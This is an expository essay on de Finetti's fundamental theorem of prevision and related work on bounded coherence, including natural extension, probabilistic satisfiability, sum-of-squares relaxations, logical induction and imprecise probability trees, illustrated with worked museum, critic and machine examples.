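In 1854 George Boole described the object of probability theory as taking the probabilities of any events and using them "to find the probability of some other event connected with them". De Finetti solved this problem for an agent that has a fair price, or exact expectation, for every gamble on a list. He called his result the fundamental theorem of probability, and it is also known as the fundamental theorem of prevision. If the agent's expectations avoid sure loss, then for any other gamble, the expectations compatible with the list form a closed interval, which may be a single point.

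*De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates* (Mundici, 2021) gives a short geometric proof for events. With $n$ possible outcomes, a distribution is a point with $n$ non-negative coordinates that sum to 1. Each exact price confines the point to a flat slice through the set of all such points. The slices meet in a closed convex region. Because this region is in one piece and the probability of the new event varies continuously across it, the values of that probability fill a closed interval. The same argument works for gambles.

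*The fundamental theorem of prevision* (Lad, Dickey and Rahman) restates the finite case as a linear program and lets the agent supply bounds on expectations, or only an ordering of them, instead of exact values. *Infinite Previsions and Finitely Additive Expectations* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2013) extends the theorem to conditional expectations and unbounded payoffs.

De Finetti's agent can price any list of gambles, even just the ones it has thought of, whereas a textbook probability measure covers a whole family of events, including their unions and intersections. If the agent later needs an exact price for one more gamble, it can choose any number in that gamble's interval without retracting its earlier prices. It then has to recalculate the other intervals, because the new price may narrow them.

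A football example from Walley and colleagues shows that even a complete joint distribution over match results can leave the probability of winning a tournament undetermined. Three teams, X, Y and Z, play each other once, and someone gives an exact probability to each of the 27 combinations of wins, draws and losses. In some combinations the leading teams finish level on points and the winner is decided on goals, which the person's probabilities don't cover. X's chance of winning the tournament can therefore be anything from 0.325 to 0.53. The person then adds rough opinions about four of the five combinations in which X might or might not win, for example that X's chance is between 0.25 and 0.75 in one of them. They have no opinion about the fifth, in which every match is a draw. These additions shrink the interval to between 0.3955 and 0.4945, less than half its earlier width.

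These extra opinions are conditional, so they correspond to bets that are called off unless the condition occurs. The linear program can include such a bet as a gamble that pays zero when it is off, but this can fail if the condition might have probability zero. Suppose someone prices a bet on an event at 0.6 and a bet against the same event at 0.5, and both bets are off unless it rains. The prices are inconsistent, but they cause no sure loss because nobody pays anything on a dry day. A program that looks for a joint distribution will find one by giving rain a probability of zero. Miranda and Zaffalon (2009), in *Natural extension as a limit of regular extensions*, show that consistency in such cases requires a sequence of joint credal sets whose conditional prices, calculated by Bayes' rule, approach the agent's own, rather than just one joint model that fits the prices.

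### The three-step plan

Suppose the museum now plans a second exhibition with the same three steps but better prospects. For each step, the director treats 0.9 as the fair price of a bet that pays one unit if the step succeeds, and commits to nothing else. Let $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ equal 1 if the corresponding step succeeds and 0 if it fails. The number of successes, N, is $X_1+X_2+X_3$, so its expectation is exactly 2.7 however the steps are related. The gamble A, which pays one unit if all three succeed, is the product $X_1X_2X_3$, and its expectation can be anything from 0.7 to 0.9.

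The lower limit comes from the hedge

$$X_1X_2X_3\ \ge\ X_1+X_2+X_3-2$$

The right-hand side is a one-unit bet on each step together with a debt of 2 units.

| Number of steps that succeed | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Payoff of the hedge | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The three bets are worth 2.7 units, so the hedge is worth 0.7, and A is worth at least as much. If somebody offered A for 0.65, the director could buy it and sell a bet on each of the three steps for 0.9 apiece, taking in 2.05 units overall. After collecting on A, the director would owe at most 2 units, and so would make at least 0.05 whatever happened. A is worth at most 0.9, because it never pays more than a bet on the first step alone, which costs 0.9.

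Neither limit can be improved, because a joint distribution reaches each one:

| Trajectory | SSS | SSF | SFS | FSS | FFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest chance that all succeed | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Highest chance that all succeed | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

In the first row, no two steps ever fail together, so the failures spoil as many exhibitions as possible. In the second row, the steps always fail together. If the steps are independent, the chance that all succeed is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, which is much closer to the bottom of the range than the top.

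Now suppose the director also commits to a 0.85 chance that steps 1 and 2 both succeed, and to the same chance for steps 2 and 3. Independence would make each of these 0.81, so the new prices rule it out. They also allow a better hedge:

$$X_1X_2X_3\ \ge\ X_1X_2+X_2X_3-X_2$$

If step 2 fails, both sides are zero. If it succeeds, the right-hand side is $X_1+X_3-1$, which is 1 when the other two steps succeed and otherwise at most 0. The hedge is worth 0.85 + 0.85 − 0.9 = 0.8, so A is worth at least 0.8. A can't be worth more than a bet on steps 1 and 2 together, which is worth 0.85. The range is now 0.8 to 0.85, a quarter of its former width.

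The director still has no price for steps 1 and 3 both succeeding, and the existing prices allow anything from 0.8 to 0.9. A price of 0.9 would fix the chance that all three steps succeed (A) at exactly 0.85, and a price of 0.8 would fix it at 0.8. A price of 0.85 would leave the range for A unchanged. The director therefore can't choose 0.9 for this pair and 0.8 for A, even though each value lies within its own interval.

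Bounds from single steps soon become weak as a plan gets longer. For $n$ steps with success probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, and no information about how they are related, the best possible limits are

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^n p_i-(n-1)\Big)\ \le\ P(\text{all succeed})\ \le\ \min_i p_i$$

If each of ten steps has a 0.9 chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed can be anything from 0 to 0.9. It is 0 if exactly one step fails on every run and each step is equally likely to be the one that fails. The expected number of successes is still exactly 9. If the steps were independent, the chance that all ten succeed would be about 0.35, but the ten probabilities alone give no reason to prefer that figure to 0.05 or 0.8.

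Knowing the joint probability of every pair of events helps less than one might expect. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) studies events of which any two are independent, though larger groups may not be. For ten possible failures with a probability of 0.1 each, its formula puts the chance of at least one failure at 0.91 or less, so complete success has a probability of at least 0.09. An older formula, which the paper proves exact when all the events are equally likely, limits the probability of complete success to at most 0.45. The director would know the exact probabilities for all ten steps and 45 pairs, and still couldn't say whether the exhibition was very unlikely to succeed or had nearly an even chance.

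### Sums, thresholds and plans that react

Every payoff that depends on three steps can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of eight simple gambles: the constant 1, the three steps, the three products of two steps, and the product of all three. If the agent has committed to the expectation of every term in that sum, it knows the payoff's expectation exactly. Otherwise it usually has only an interval, though it may still know the exact value if the prices rule out some trajectories. For example, a fair price of 1 on each step makes success on all three certain.

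The payoff N uses only the three single-step terms. So would a version that paid different amounts for different steps, which is why payoffs that add up over time are so convenient for an agent without a joint distribution. Other payoffs bring in the products. Suppose a sponsor pays the museum one unit if at least two of the three steps succeed. This payoff is

$$X_1X_2+X_1X_3+X_2X_3-2X_1X_2X_3$$

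If the only commitments are prices of 0.9 on each of three steps succeeding, the probability that at least two succeed can be anything from 0.85 to 1. The lower limit comes from a hedge that pays (N − 1)/2, where N is the number of steps that succeed. The hedge has an expectation of 0.85 and never pays more than a bet that pays 1 if at least two steps succeed. The probability is exactly 0.85 when the only possible outcomes are one success or three. If the steps were independent, it would be 0.972.

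A plan that reacts to earlier steps also multiplies them together. Suppose the museum can spend half a unit courting the painting's owner, and gains one unit if the loan comes through. If it spends the money whatever happens, the expected gain is exactly 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4. If it does so only after failing to win the grant, its payoff is

$$(1-X_1)(X_2-0.5)=X_2+0.5X_1-X_1X_2-0.5$$

The expected gain can now be anything from −0.05 to 0.05, because the director hasn't said whether losing the grant makes the loan less likely. A price of 0.85 for both steps succeeding would fix the expected gain at exactly zero. So a reactive plan needs some information about how the steps are related, but not always a full joint distribution. A plan with ten steps has 1,023 products of one or more steps, and if the plan responds to everything that has happened so far, it can involve many of them. An agent can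 organise such commitments one step at a time, but doing so already restricts the joint distribution substantially.

A forecaster who only has to report totals therefore doesn't need a joint distribution. But an agent that adjusts its actions in response to events needs expectations for the gambles its plan creates, which it may never have considered before.

### Filling in the joint distribution

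An agent can get rid of the intervals by choosing one joint distribution that fits its prices. That distribution belongs to the credal set, so its expectations lie within the bounds from natural extension. It can still mislead the agent into trading at prices that its original commitments don't support. For example, a director who commits only to 0.9 for each step has no reason to sell A at 0.75, but would sell at that price after also assuming independence.

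The simplest way to extend known probabilities of single events to a joint distribution is to assume the events are independent. *Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2009) measures how far this assumption can understate the expected cost of a decision. It defines the correlation gap as the ratio of the expected cost under the worst joint distribution with those probabilities to the expected cost under independence.

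If a loss never falls as more events occur, and each further event adds less to it, the gap is at most $e/(e-1)$, about 1.58. A decision that is best under independence then has a worst-case expected loss at most 1.58 times that of the most cautious decision. A fixed loss incurred if anything goes wrong meets these conditions. For the ten-step plan, the chance of some failure is 0.65 under independence and 1 at worst, a ratio of about 1.54. Although that ratio is modest, the chance of success falls from 0.35 to 0.

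When each further event adds more to the cost than the last, the loss from wrongly assuming independence can grow exponentially with the number of events. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, each of a supplier's ten customers will demand one unit with probability 1/2. Capacity bought in advance costs 1 per unit for up to nine units, or 12 in total for ten, and each missing unit costs 1,024 later. If demands are independent, all ten customers order only once in 1,024 times, so it is best to buy nine units, for an expected total of 10. If the customers always order together, each still orders with probability 1/2, but all ten now order half the time. The expected total for nine units is then 521, compared with 12 for full capacity.

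Maximum entropy, which Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957, chooses the distribution that fits the prices and is otherwise as spread out as possible, meaning the one that maximises $-\sum_\omega p(\omega)\log p(\omega)$. If the director has priced only single steps, the steps are again independent and A gets 0.729. If the director has also priced the two pairs that include step 2 at 0.85 each, steps 1 and 3 are independent given the outcome of step 2, and the chance that all three succeed is 0.85 × 0.85 / 0.9, or about 0.803. Pricing the remaining pair at 0.85 too raises this to about 0.813, although the range of possible values stays at 0.8 to 0.85.

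The usual defence of maximum entropy, that it adds no information beyond the prices, is true if we measure information by entropy, but it doesn't make 0.803 a better-supported price for A than 0.84. Experiments in *Maximum Entropy Function Learning* suggest that the principle predicts how people extrapolate from limited data, but they give no evidence about how the steps of a particular plan are related.

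A Bayesian network is a more flexible completion. It is a diagram in which arrows connect variables without forming a loop. The joint distribution is the product of each variable's probability given the variables with arrows into it. A diagram with no arrows represents full independence. In a chain, each step depends directly only on the one before, so a plan of 300 steps needs 599 numbers instead of about $2\times10^{90}$. The best practical argument for completing the joint distribution is that, with enough structure, a complete belief can be specified with few numbers. This reduction comes entirely from the missing arrows, each of which is a claim about the world.

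Spiegler (2014), in *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, uses such networks to model people who misunderstand how things are related. He also describes how someone could innocently arrive at one. Suppose some rows of a large spreadsheet record steps 1 and 2, and the others record steps 2 and 3. An analyst fills in each missing entry with a random draw from the rows that have the same result for step 2. The completed spreadsheet looks like a record of all three steps, and its frequencies are those of a chain. For the museum, the estimated chance that all three steps succeed would again be 0.803. In *Data monkeys*, which develops this procedure, the people who use the completed spreadsheet can't tell the real entries from the invented ones.

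Spiegler gives an example in which a government makes this mistake about its own policy. In each period, the government chooses austerity or spending. Growth is high half the time under either policy, and debt is high only when the government spends and growth is low. The government believes that policy affects debt, that debt affects growth, and that policy and growth have no other connection.

Suppose it has chosen each policy half the time. It correctly observes that debt is always low under austerity and low half the time under spending. It also observes that growth is high in two thirds of low-debt periods and in no high-debt periods. It chains these facts together and concludes that growth is high with probability 2/3 under austerity and 1/3 under spending, when the true probability is 1/2 under both.

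Natural extension gives a different answer from the same two sets of observations. The chance of high growth is between 1/2 and 1 under austerity, and between 0 and 1/2 under spending. The true chance is 1/2 under both. A government that used these bounds would know that policy might have no effect on growth, and could collect data on policy and growth together. The government in Spiegler's model never does this. If it values growth at least four times as much as the benefits of spending, it can settle into permanent austerity, and the data it then collects will never correct its mistaken belief.

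Leaving out a single arrow can turn an expected profit into a loss. Spiegler discusses a buyer who bids for an object whose value only the seller knows. Suppose the seller's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the seller accepts any bid above that value, and the object is worth 0.1 more to the buyer. A buyer who knows the separate distributions of values and asking prices, but omits the arrow between them and so treats them as independent, will bid 0.3 and expect to gain 0.09. But the seller accepts that bid only when the seller's value is below 0.3, which makes it 0.15 on average, so the buyer loses an average of 0.015 per bid. The best bid is 0.1, with an expected gain of 0.005.

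An agent with good reason to believe that two steps are independent should use that belief, which is as much a part of its evidence as any price. If it assumes independence only to get a number, it can use the bounds to check whether its decision would change anywhere between them. If the decision stays the same, the missing correlations don't matter for it. Otherwise, the difference in expected payoff indicates how much it is worth spending to learn them, which is one of the uses Agrawal and colleagues suggest for the correlation gap.

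## The difficulty of staying consistent without a joint distribution

An agent who sets many prices may find it hard to tell whether those prices avoid sure loss. Suppose three critics will review the museum's exhibition, and each will either recommend it or not. The director thinks each critic is as likely as not to recommend it, and that critics like to disagree. For each pair of critics, the director will pay up to 0.7 for a bet that pays one unit if the two disagree.

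A price of 0.7 for a bet that two critics disagree is coherent for any one pair. The two could both recommend the exhibition with probability 0.15, both reject it with probability 0.15, and split either way with probability 0.35 each, which gives each critic an even chance of recommending it. But with three critics and only two possible verdicts, either all three agree and no pair disagrees, or one critic stands alone and exactly two pairs disagree. The three bets cost 2.1 units and pay at most 2, so the director loses at least 0.1 whatever the critics write. Natural extension would have revealed the problem before the director priced the third bet, because pricing two of the pairs at 0.7 already committed the director to selling the third bet at any price above 0.6.

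Checking every group of three critics can miss an inconsistency. With five critics and a price of 0.65 for a bet that a given pair disagrees, every group of three or four passes. But all ten bets together cost 6.5 units and pay at most 6, because no more than six pairs can disagree.

| Critics | Pairs | Most pairs that can disagree | Highest consistent price per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.667 |
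| 4 | 6 | 4 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 45 | 25 | 0.556 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 2,500 | 0.505 |

These limits are easy to find because every pair has the same price, so splitting the critics as evenly as possible produces the most disagreement. When the stakes differ from pair to pair, finding the limit requires dividing the critics into two camps so that the total stake on pairs split between the camps is as large as possible. This is the maximum cut problem, and no known method solves it quickly in every case.

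### Why checking prices is hard

Probabilistic satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a list of probabilities for logical statements fits any joint distribution, and so whether it avoids sure loss. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who believes that a disease appears only in people with at least two of three genes, while studies find each gene in 60% of patients. The doctor's hypothesis requires an average of at least two genes per patient, but the studies give 1.8. Someone who bets against the doctor on both the hypothesis and the data is certain to make at least 0.2 units.

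Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (1988) that the general problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if one can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time polynomial in the size of the problem. It is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

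Part of the difficulty comes from logic. If every probability on the list is 1, the question is simply whether all the statements can be true together, which is the original NP-complete problem. But Georgakopoulos and his co-authors also showed that probabilities can make an easy logical problem hard. Their proof translates a graph-colouring problem into prices, and it works equally well for paintings and rooms. Suppose a curator must put each painting in one of three rooms, and certain pairs of paintings must not share a room. Consider these prices:

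- For each painting and each room, the probability that the painting is in that room is 1/3.
- The probability that a painting is in two rooms at once is 0.
- The probability that a forbidden pair shares a room is 0.

Each price concerns at most two simple statements. Suppose some joint distribution fits all the prices. Each painting then has a probability of 1/3 of being in each of the three rooms and can't be in two at once, so these probabilities add up to 1. Every outcome with a positive probability therefore puts each painting in exactly one room and breaks no rule. Conversely, if the curator finds one acceptable arrangement, moving every painting one room along gives a second, and moving them again gives a third. Assigning each arrangement a probability of 1/3 fits all the prices. The prices are therefore consistent exactly when an acceptable arrangement exists, and deciding whether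 one exists is NP-complete. Without the prices of 1/3, only certainties about one or two statements at a time would remain, and a computer could quickly test whether those are consistent.

A consistent list of prices has a short proof of its consistency. If an agent's $k$ expectations are consistent, some joint distribution with at most $k+1$ possible trajectories fits them all. Each trajectory can be plotted as a point whose $k$ coordinates are the payoffs of the $k$ gambles. The agent's expectations form another point, and a joint distribution fits them exactly when this point is a weighted average of trajectory points. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in $k$ dimensions can be written as a weighted average of at most $k+1$ of them. For example, the director's three prices of 0.9 for the second exhibition fitted a distribution with four possible trajectories. Twenty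 consistent prices for a plan of 300 steps would fit one with at most 21.

Anyone who has these 21 trajectories and their probabilities can quickly check that the prices are consistent, but finding the trajectories and probabilities is difficult. They show only this consistency and would make a poor set of beliefs, since they give every other future a probability of zero and offer no guidance if one of those futures starts to happen.

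In practice, programs often find such a distribution by column generation. A program starts with $k+1$ trajectories, solves a small linear program, searches for one more trajectory that would improve the fit, and repeats. The search is NP-complete, but Finger's version passes it to a standard logic solver, and these are often fast. When each statement involves at most two variables and the links between variables form no loops, a method from Georgakopoulos and colleagues runs in polynomial time. Prices that link steps 1 and 2 of a plan, and steps 2 and 3, form a chain. Adding a price that links steps 1 and 3 creates a loop, as in the problem with the three critics.

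Other commitments make the problem harder. An agent that calls two events independent without giving their probabilities is stating that one unknown probability is the product of two others. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025) describes how the difficulty depends on what the agent can express. Once products are allowed, checking consistency is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

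An agent can be coherent without choosing a joint distribution, but it must know whether one exists. In general this takes logical omniscience, which means knowing every logical consequence of what one accepts. The only coherent price for a bet on the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 0 or 1, as it is for a perfect Bayesian.

An agent with separate buying and selling prices can easily avoid sure loss by lowering its buying prices until none exceeds the expectation given by a joint distribution it already knows. For example, if the critics decided by tossing independent fair coins, each pair would disagree with probability 1/2, so a director who pays no more than 0.5 per pair avoids sure loss with any number of critics. The director may still be incoherent and miss some good deals.

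### Looking at two bets at a time

A simple way to weaken coherence is to limit the number of bets in the packages that an agent has to check. Pelessoni and Vicig (2016), in *2-coherent and 2-convex Conditional Lower Previsions*, study a standard called 2-coherence, which looks at no more than two. For unconditional prices, it requires that for any two priced gambles $f_0$ and $f_1$, any stake $s_1\ge 0$ and any stake $s_0$, positive or negative,

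$$\sup_{\omega}\Big(s_1\big[f_1(\omega)-\underline{P}(f_1)\big]-s_0\big[f_0(\omega)-\underline{P}(f_0)\big]\Big)\ge 0$$

A negative $s_0$ means the agent buys both gambles, and a positive $s_0$ means it buys $f_1$ and sells $f_0$ at its own buying price. The director's prices of 0.7 pass this test. Any two pairs of critics can disagree at once, so buying two of the bets might bring a gain. One pair can also disagree while another agrees, so buying the bet on the first pair and selling the bet on the second might bring a gain too.

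Pelessoni and Vicig show that when an agent has priced a linear space of gambles, 2-coherence keeps every requirement of coherence except superadditivity, the rule that a bundle is worth at least the sum of its parts. A limit of three bets restores that rule, because testing it requires only buying two gambles and selling their sum. On a linear space, a limit of three or more bets is therefore as strong as full coherence.

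When an agent prices only some gambles, a consistency test limited to three bets can be weaker than the full test, and the agent may be unable to extend its prices to other gambles without failing the limited test. In an example that Pelessoni and Vicig develop from Walley, there are four possible outcomes, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. An agent pays 1/2 for a one-unit bet on any set of two or three outcomes that includes $a$, and nothing for a bet on any other set except all four. These prices pass every test with three bets. But bets on "$a$ or $b$", "$a$ or $c$" and "$a$ or $d$" together pay three units if $a$ happens and one unit otherwise. They cost 1.5 units in total, so a bet on $a$ alone should be worth at least 1/4, but the agent pays nothing for it. If the agent extends these prices to every gamble on the four outcomes, the extended prices must fail a three-bet test.

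The larger drawback of 2-coherence is that an agent can infer less. When it prices a new gamble, it may hedge with only one of its existing bets at a time. For the museum's second exhibition, this restriction puts the expected number of successes anywhere from 0.9 to 2.9, instead of at exactly 2.7. The lower limit on the chance that all three steps succeed falls from 0.7 to 0. Pelessoni and Vicig (2017), in *Weakly Consistent Extensions of Lower Previsions*, accept that vaguer inferences are a drawback, and they don't consider 2-coherence a realistic replacement for coherence in every case. They are more interested in how many properties of coherent prices still hold under such a weak standard.

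Anyone who can combine three bets can exploit a 2-coherent director, and because 2-coherence doesn't limit stakes, they can make the loss as large as they like. 2-coherence also still requires logical omniscience. An agent that pays 0.5 for a single bet on a complicated statement violates 2-coherence if the statement is a contradiction the agent hasn't recognized, so the number of bets in a package is a poor measure of how hard its losses are to detect.

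### Forbidding only the losses an agent can find

*Sum-Of-Squares for bounded rationality* (Benavoli, Facchini and colleagues, 2017) limits the agent's reasoning instead. The agent, Alice, considers gambles whose payoffs are polynomials in some uncertain quantities. Coherence would require her to accept every polynomial that is never negative, but recognising these is NP-hard. In the paper, she only has to accept those that are sums of squares, such as $\tfrac14-x(1-x)$, which equals $(x-\tfrac12)^2$. She also has to refuse a gamble that always loses, but only if a sum of squares proves that it does. When the degree of the polynomials is fixed, a computer can search for these proofs in polynomial time using semidefinite programming, an extension of linear programming.

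Alice's prices correspond to a set of pseudo-expectations instead of a credal set. Pseudo-expectations have some of the properties of real expectations. A pseudo-expectation of degree $d$ assigns a number $\tilde{E}[q]$ to every polynomial $q$ of degree at most $d$. It respects addition and scaling, assigns 1 to the constant 1, and never assigns a negative value to a square. It must also respect any equations the agent knows to hold.

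To apply this to the three critics, let $x$, $y$ and $z$ equal 1 for a recommendation and −1 for a rejection, so that $x^2=y^2=z^2=1$. If two critics disagree with probability 0.7, the expectation of their product is 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4. At degree 2, the most demanding test of these prices is the square of $w=x+y+z$. Its value is

$$\tilde{E}[w^2]=3+6\times(-0.4)=0.6$$

This isn't negative, so the prices pass. But a sum of three odd numbers is odd, so $w^2$ can only be 1 or 9, and its expectation can't really be below 1. A test at degree 4 detects the problem through the identity

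$$w^2-1=\tfrac18\,(w^2-1)^2$$

which holds for both possible values of $w^2$. The right-hand side is a square, so a pseudo-expectation of degree 4 has to give $w^2$ a value of at least 1. *Disordered Systems Insights on Computational Hardness* (2022) works through the extreme version of this example, in which each product has a pseudo-expectation of −1/2 and each pair therefore disagrees with probability 0.75. It presents the pseudo-expectation as the work of a "Charlatan" who claims to have a joint distribution but answers questions only about polynomials of low degree.

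The director's prices fit a joint distribution only if it includes a negative probability. Each critic has a 0.35 probability of disagreeing with the other two, and the probability that all three agree is −0.05. These four probabilities sum to 1, and each pair disagrees with probability 0.7. Benavoli and colleagues point out that the standard theory treats negative probabilities as a sign of incoherence, whereas here they follow from limited reasoning. *Computational Complexity and the Nature of Quantum Mechanics* (2019) goes much further and argues that quantum theory is a theory of probability for agents whose rationality is limited to polynomial-time computation.

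If Alice's initial commitments avoid sure loss, this weaker standard is safe. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the lower price it gives for any new gamble is never above the one from full natural extension, so at worst she offers too little. If her commitments are inconsistent in a way she can't detect, she may accept a bet that is certain to lose. For example, the gamble $1+x^4y^2+x^2y^4-x^2y^2$ always pays at least 26/27 of a unit, but it isn't a sum of squares. Benavoli and colleagues find a pseudo-expectation under which its value is −31, so Alice may agree to take the other side.

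Critics can point to a result by Goemans and Williamson that limits an agent's sure losses on some bets. *Disordered Systems Insights on Computational Hardness* explains this result, which compares the degree-2 value of a cut with the true maximum. It implies that if a director's prices pass the test at degree 2, any package of bets that pairs will disagree has a possible outcome that returns at least 87.8% of its cost. The director can still face a sure loss on such a package, but it can't exceed about 12% of what the director spends.

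Raising the degree doesn't always help. With an odd number $n$ of critics, sums of squares need degree $n+1$ to prove that the verdicts can't split evenly. With 101 critics, a director who tests prices up to degree 100 could pay 2,550.25 units for bets on all 5,050 pairs, which return at most 2,550. The guaranteed loss is only a quarter of a unit, but anyone who notices that 101 is odd can collect it. Alice's standard rules out only the losses that one fast method can find, and a bettor with a different fast method may find others.

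Barak, Hopkins and colleagues (2016), in *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem*, interpret pseudo-expectations as the beliefs of an observer with limited computing power. Suppose each pair of $n$ people is linked with probability 1/2, and links are then added so that everyone in some hidden group of $\omega$ people is linked to everyone else in it. If this is the only such group, the network determines who is in it, and a perfect reasoner would give each person a probability of 0 or 1 of being a member. An observer who can't find the group might sensibly start at $\omega/n$ for everyone and go higher for people with many links.

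This is an attractive account of reasonable belief under limited computation, but it also allows detailed beliefs about things that don't exist. For example, the largest fully linked group in a purely random network has about $2\log_2 n$ members. Barak and his co-authors prove that, for any fixed degree and a large enough network, there is usually a pseudo-expectation that describes a group of nearly $\sqrt{n}$ members.

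### Consistency in the long run

Paul Christiano's technical report *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics* (2014) applies a similar relaxation to the sentences of first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics. It proposes a tractable algorithm that assigns probabilities to sentences and revises them as evidence arrives. The probabilities have to satisfy only the logical constraints that a bounded reasoner can check. As with Alice, a bettor who finds a contradiction the algorithm doesn't check for can still profit by betting against its probabilities.

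*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets a standard for how prices behave over time. Each day, a market posts prices for mathematical sentences, where a share in a sentence is worth one unit if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A separate process keeps proving theorems. A trader is any strategy computable in polynomial time, and its trades may depend continuously on the prices. On each day, the trader's holdings have a value in every world that the theorems proved so far don't rule out. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit but rise without bound over time. The market is a logical inductor if no trader exploits it.

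The paper gives an algorithm that meets this standard. Each day it considers a growing list of traders, gives each a budget, and combines their trades. It looks for prices at which the combined trades can gain at most a tiny amount in any world. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because the trades vary continuously with the prices. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, but it shows that a computable reasoner can meet the standard.

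Suppose that every day this market takes three new sentences and, as the director did with the critics, sets a price of 0.7 on a bet that each pair differs in truth value. A trader who sells all three bets makes at least 0.1 units a day in every possible world, and so exploits the market. In a logical inductor, the total price of such bets can therefore exceed 2 by any fixed margin on only finitely many days. In the limit, its prices for all sentences form a coherent probability distribution. A logical inductor can also learn patterns well before it has proofs. For example, it eventually assigns a probability of about 1/10 to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, if no trader can predict such digits better.

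A logical inductor's prices may be incoherent on any given day, and a trader that runs in polynomial time can profit from that, though only by a limited total amount. The definition sets no advance limit on how large the total will be or when the losses will stop. One could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and still have a logical inductor. The definition doesn't cover traders that need more than polynomial time, and they may be able to profit indefinitely. A logical inductor also gives each sentence a single price, not an interval, so its prices are precise even when they are not yet coherent.

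*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) gives a similar guarantee for choices. If an agent that meets the paper's standard can efficiently determine, in each round, that some option is worth at least a certain amount, then in the long run it earns at least that much on average. The paper treats this result as protection against schemes that extract money. The guarantee protects an agent that faces the same kind of choice many times, but it doesn't help a director who makes one large purchase, because it covers only the long-run average.

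*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much a model can be forced to lose if its predictions before and after seeing new data are inconsistent. Suppose that a forecasting model gives rain a probability of 0.7, but the probabilities it would give after each possible pressure reading average only 0.6, weighted by how likely it thinks each reading is. A bettor can then guarantee the model a loss by betting both before and after the reading. If the rules cap what the model can owe, the largest share of the model's wealth that the bettor can extract for certain is $D/(1+D)$, where $D$ is the gap between the initial probability and that average. Here that is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%.

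The same calculation shows that a model can imply a joint distribution that nobody wrote down. Multiplying the probability of each reading by the probability of rain after that reading gives a joint distribution over readings and rain. The model is coherent about rain if the probability of rain under this distribution matches its present forecast. Reason and colleagues apply the test only to the prediction and update at hand, so a model that passes may still be incoherent in its other predictions.

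They also find that incoherence doesn't always matter for a decision, since a gap of the same size for every option hardly affects which one looks best. In their experiments on choosing which data to collect next, formulas that are equivalent for a coherent model often led to different choices under every approximate model they tested. But how much these disagreements hurt the results depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were. An agent that can run only a few consistency checks should therefore start with the prices that could change its next decision.

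## Beliefs about whole trajectories built from one-step beliefs

The director's prices for the three critics caused a sure loss because each concerned a different pair of critics, and the three pairs formed a loop. An agent can avoid such loops by pricing only what happens next. It prices the first critic's verdict, then the second critic's verdict after each verdict the first might give, then the third critic's after each possible pair of verdicts. If each of these one-step beliefs is coherent by itself, they are coherent together, so the agent never has to search for a sure loss. But it has to use these beliefs to calculate the chance that the first and third critics disagree, and can't set that price separately.

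*Imprecise Probability Trees* (de Cooman and Hermans, 2008) gives a theory of beliefs about whole trajectories built from one-step beliefs. It starts from an event tree, in which each point is a history so far and branches into the possible next events. A trajectory is a complete path through the tree. Each point is given a local model, which is a credal set for the next event only, given the history so far. The tree with its local models is called an imprecise probability tree. If every local model contains a single distribution, multiplying the probabilities along the branches gives an ordinary joint distribution.

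Agents often have evidence about a single step. *A Particular Upper Expectation as Global Belief Model* (T'Joens, De Bock and de Cooman, 2020) gives the examples of the chance of rain tomorrow and a shop's expected sales on a single day. The shopkeeper may want to know the chance of being out of stock on some later day, which depends on a whole sequence of sales and is much harder to estimate directly.

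A local model describes what the agent now thinks would follow a given history. De Cooman and Hermans stress that this may differ from what the agent will think if that history occurs.

### Working backwards

Suppose a machine is either working or broken each day. The chance that it works tomorrow is between 0.8 and 0.9 if it is working today, and between 0.3 and 0.5 if it is broken today. Nothing else about its past changes these intervals. The machine is working now, and we want to find the chance that it will be working in two days.

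The calculation starts at the end. Tomorrow, a one-unit bet that the machine works the day after will have a lower expectation of 0.8 if the machine is then working and 0.3 if it is broken. So today's problem is to find the lower expectation of a gamble that pays 0.8 or 0.3 depending on tomorrow's state. The worst case gives "working" its lowest chance, 0.8, and the answer is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. The upper expectation is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. Repeating the step extends the forecast by another day:

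| Days ahead | Chance of working, if working now | Chance of working, if broken now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.70 to 0.86 | 0.45 to 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.65 to 0.844 | 0.525 to 0.78 |

In general, let $h$ be a history, $x$ a possible next event, $hx$ the history extended by $x$, and $\mathcal{M}_h$ the local credal set after $h$. On a complete trajectory $\omega$, the lower expectation of a gamble $f$ is simply its payoff, $f(\omega)$. At every earlier point,

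$$\underline{E}(f\mid h)=\min_{p\in\mathcal{M}_h}\ \sum_x p(x)\,\underline{E}(f\mid hx)$$

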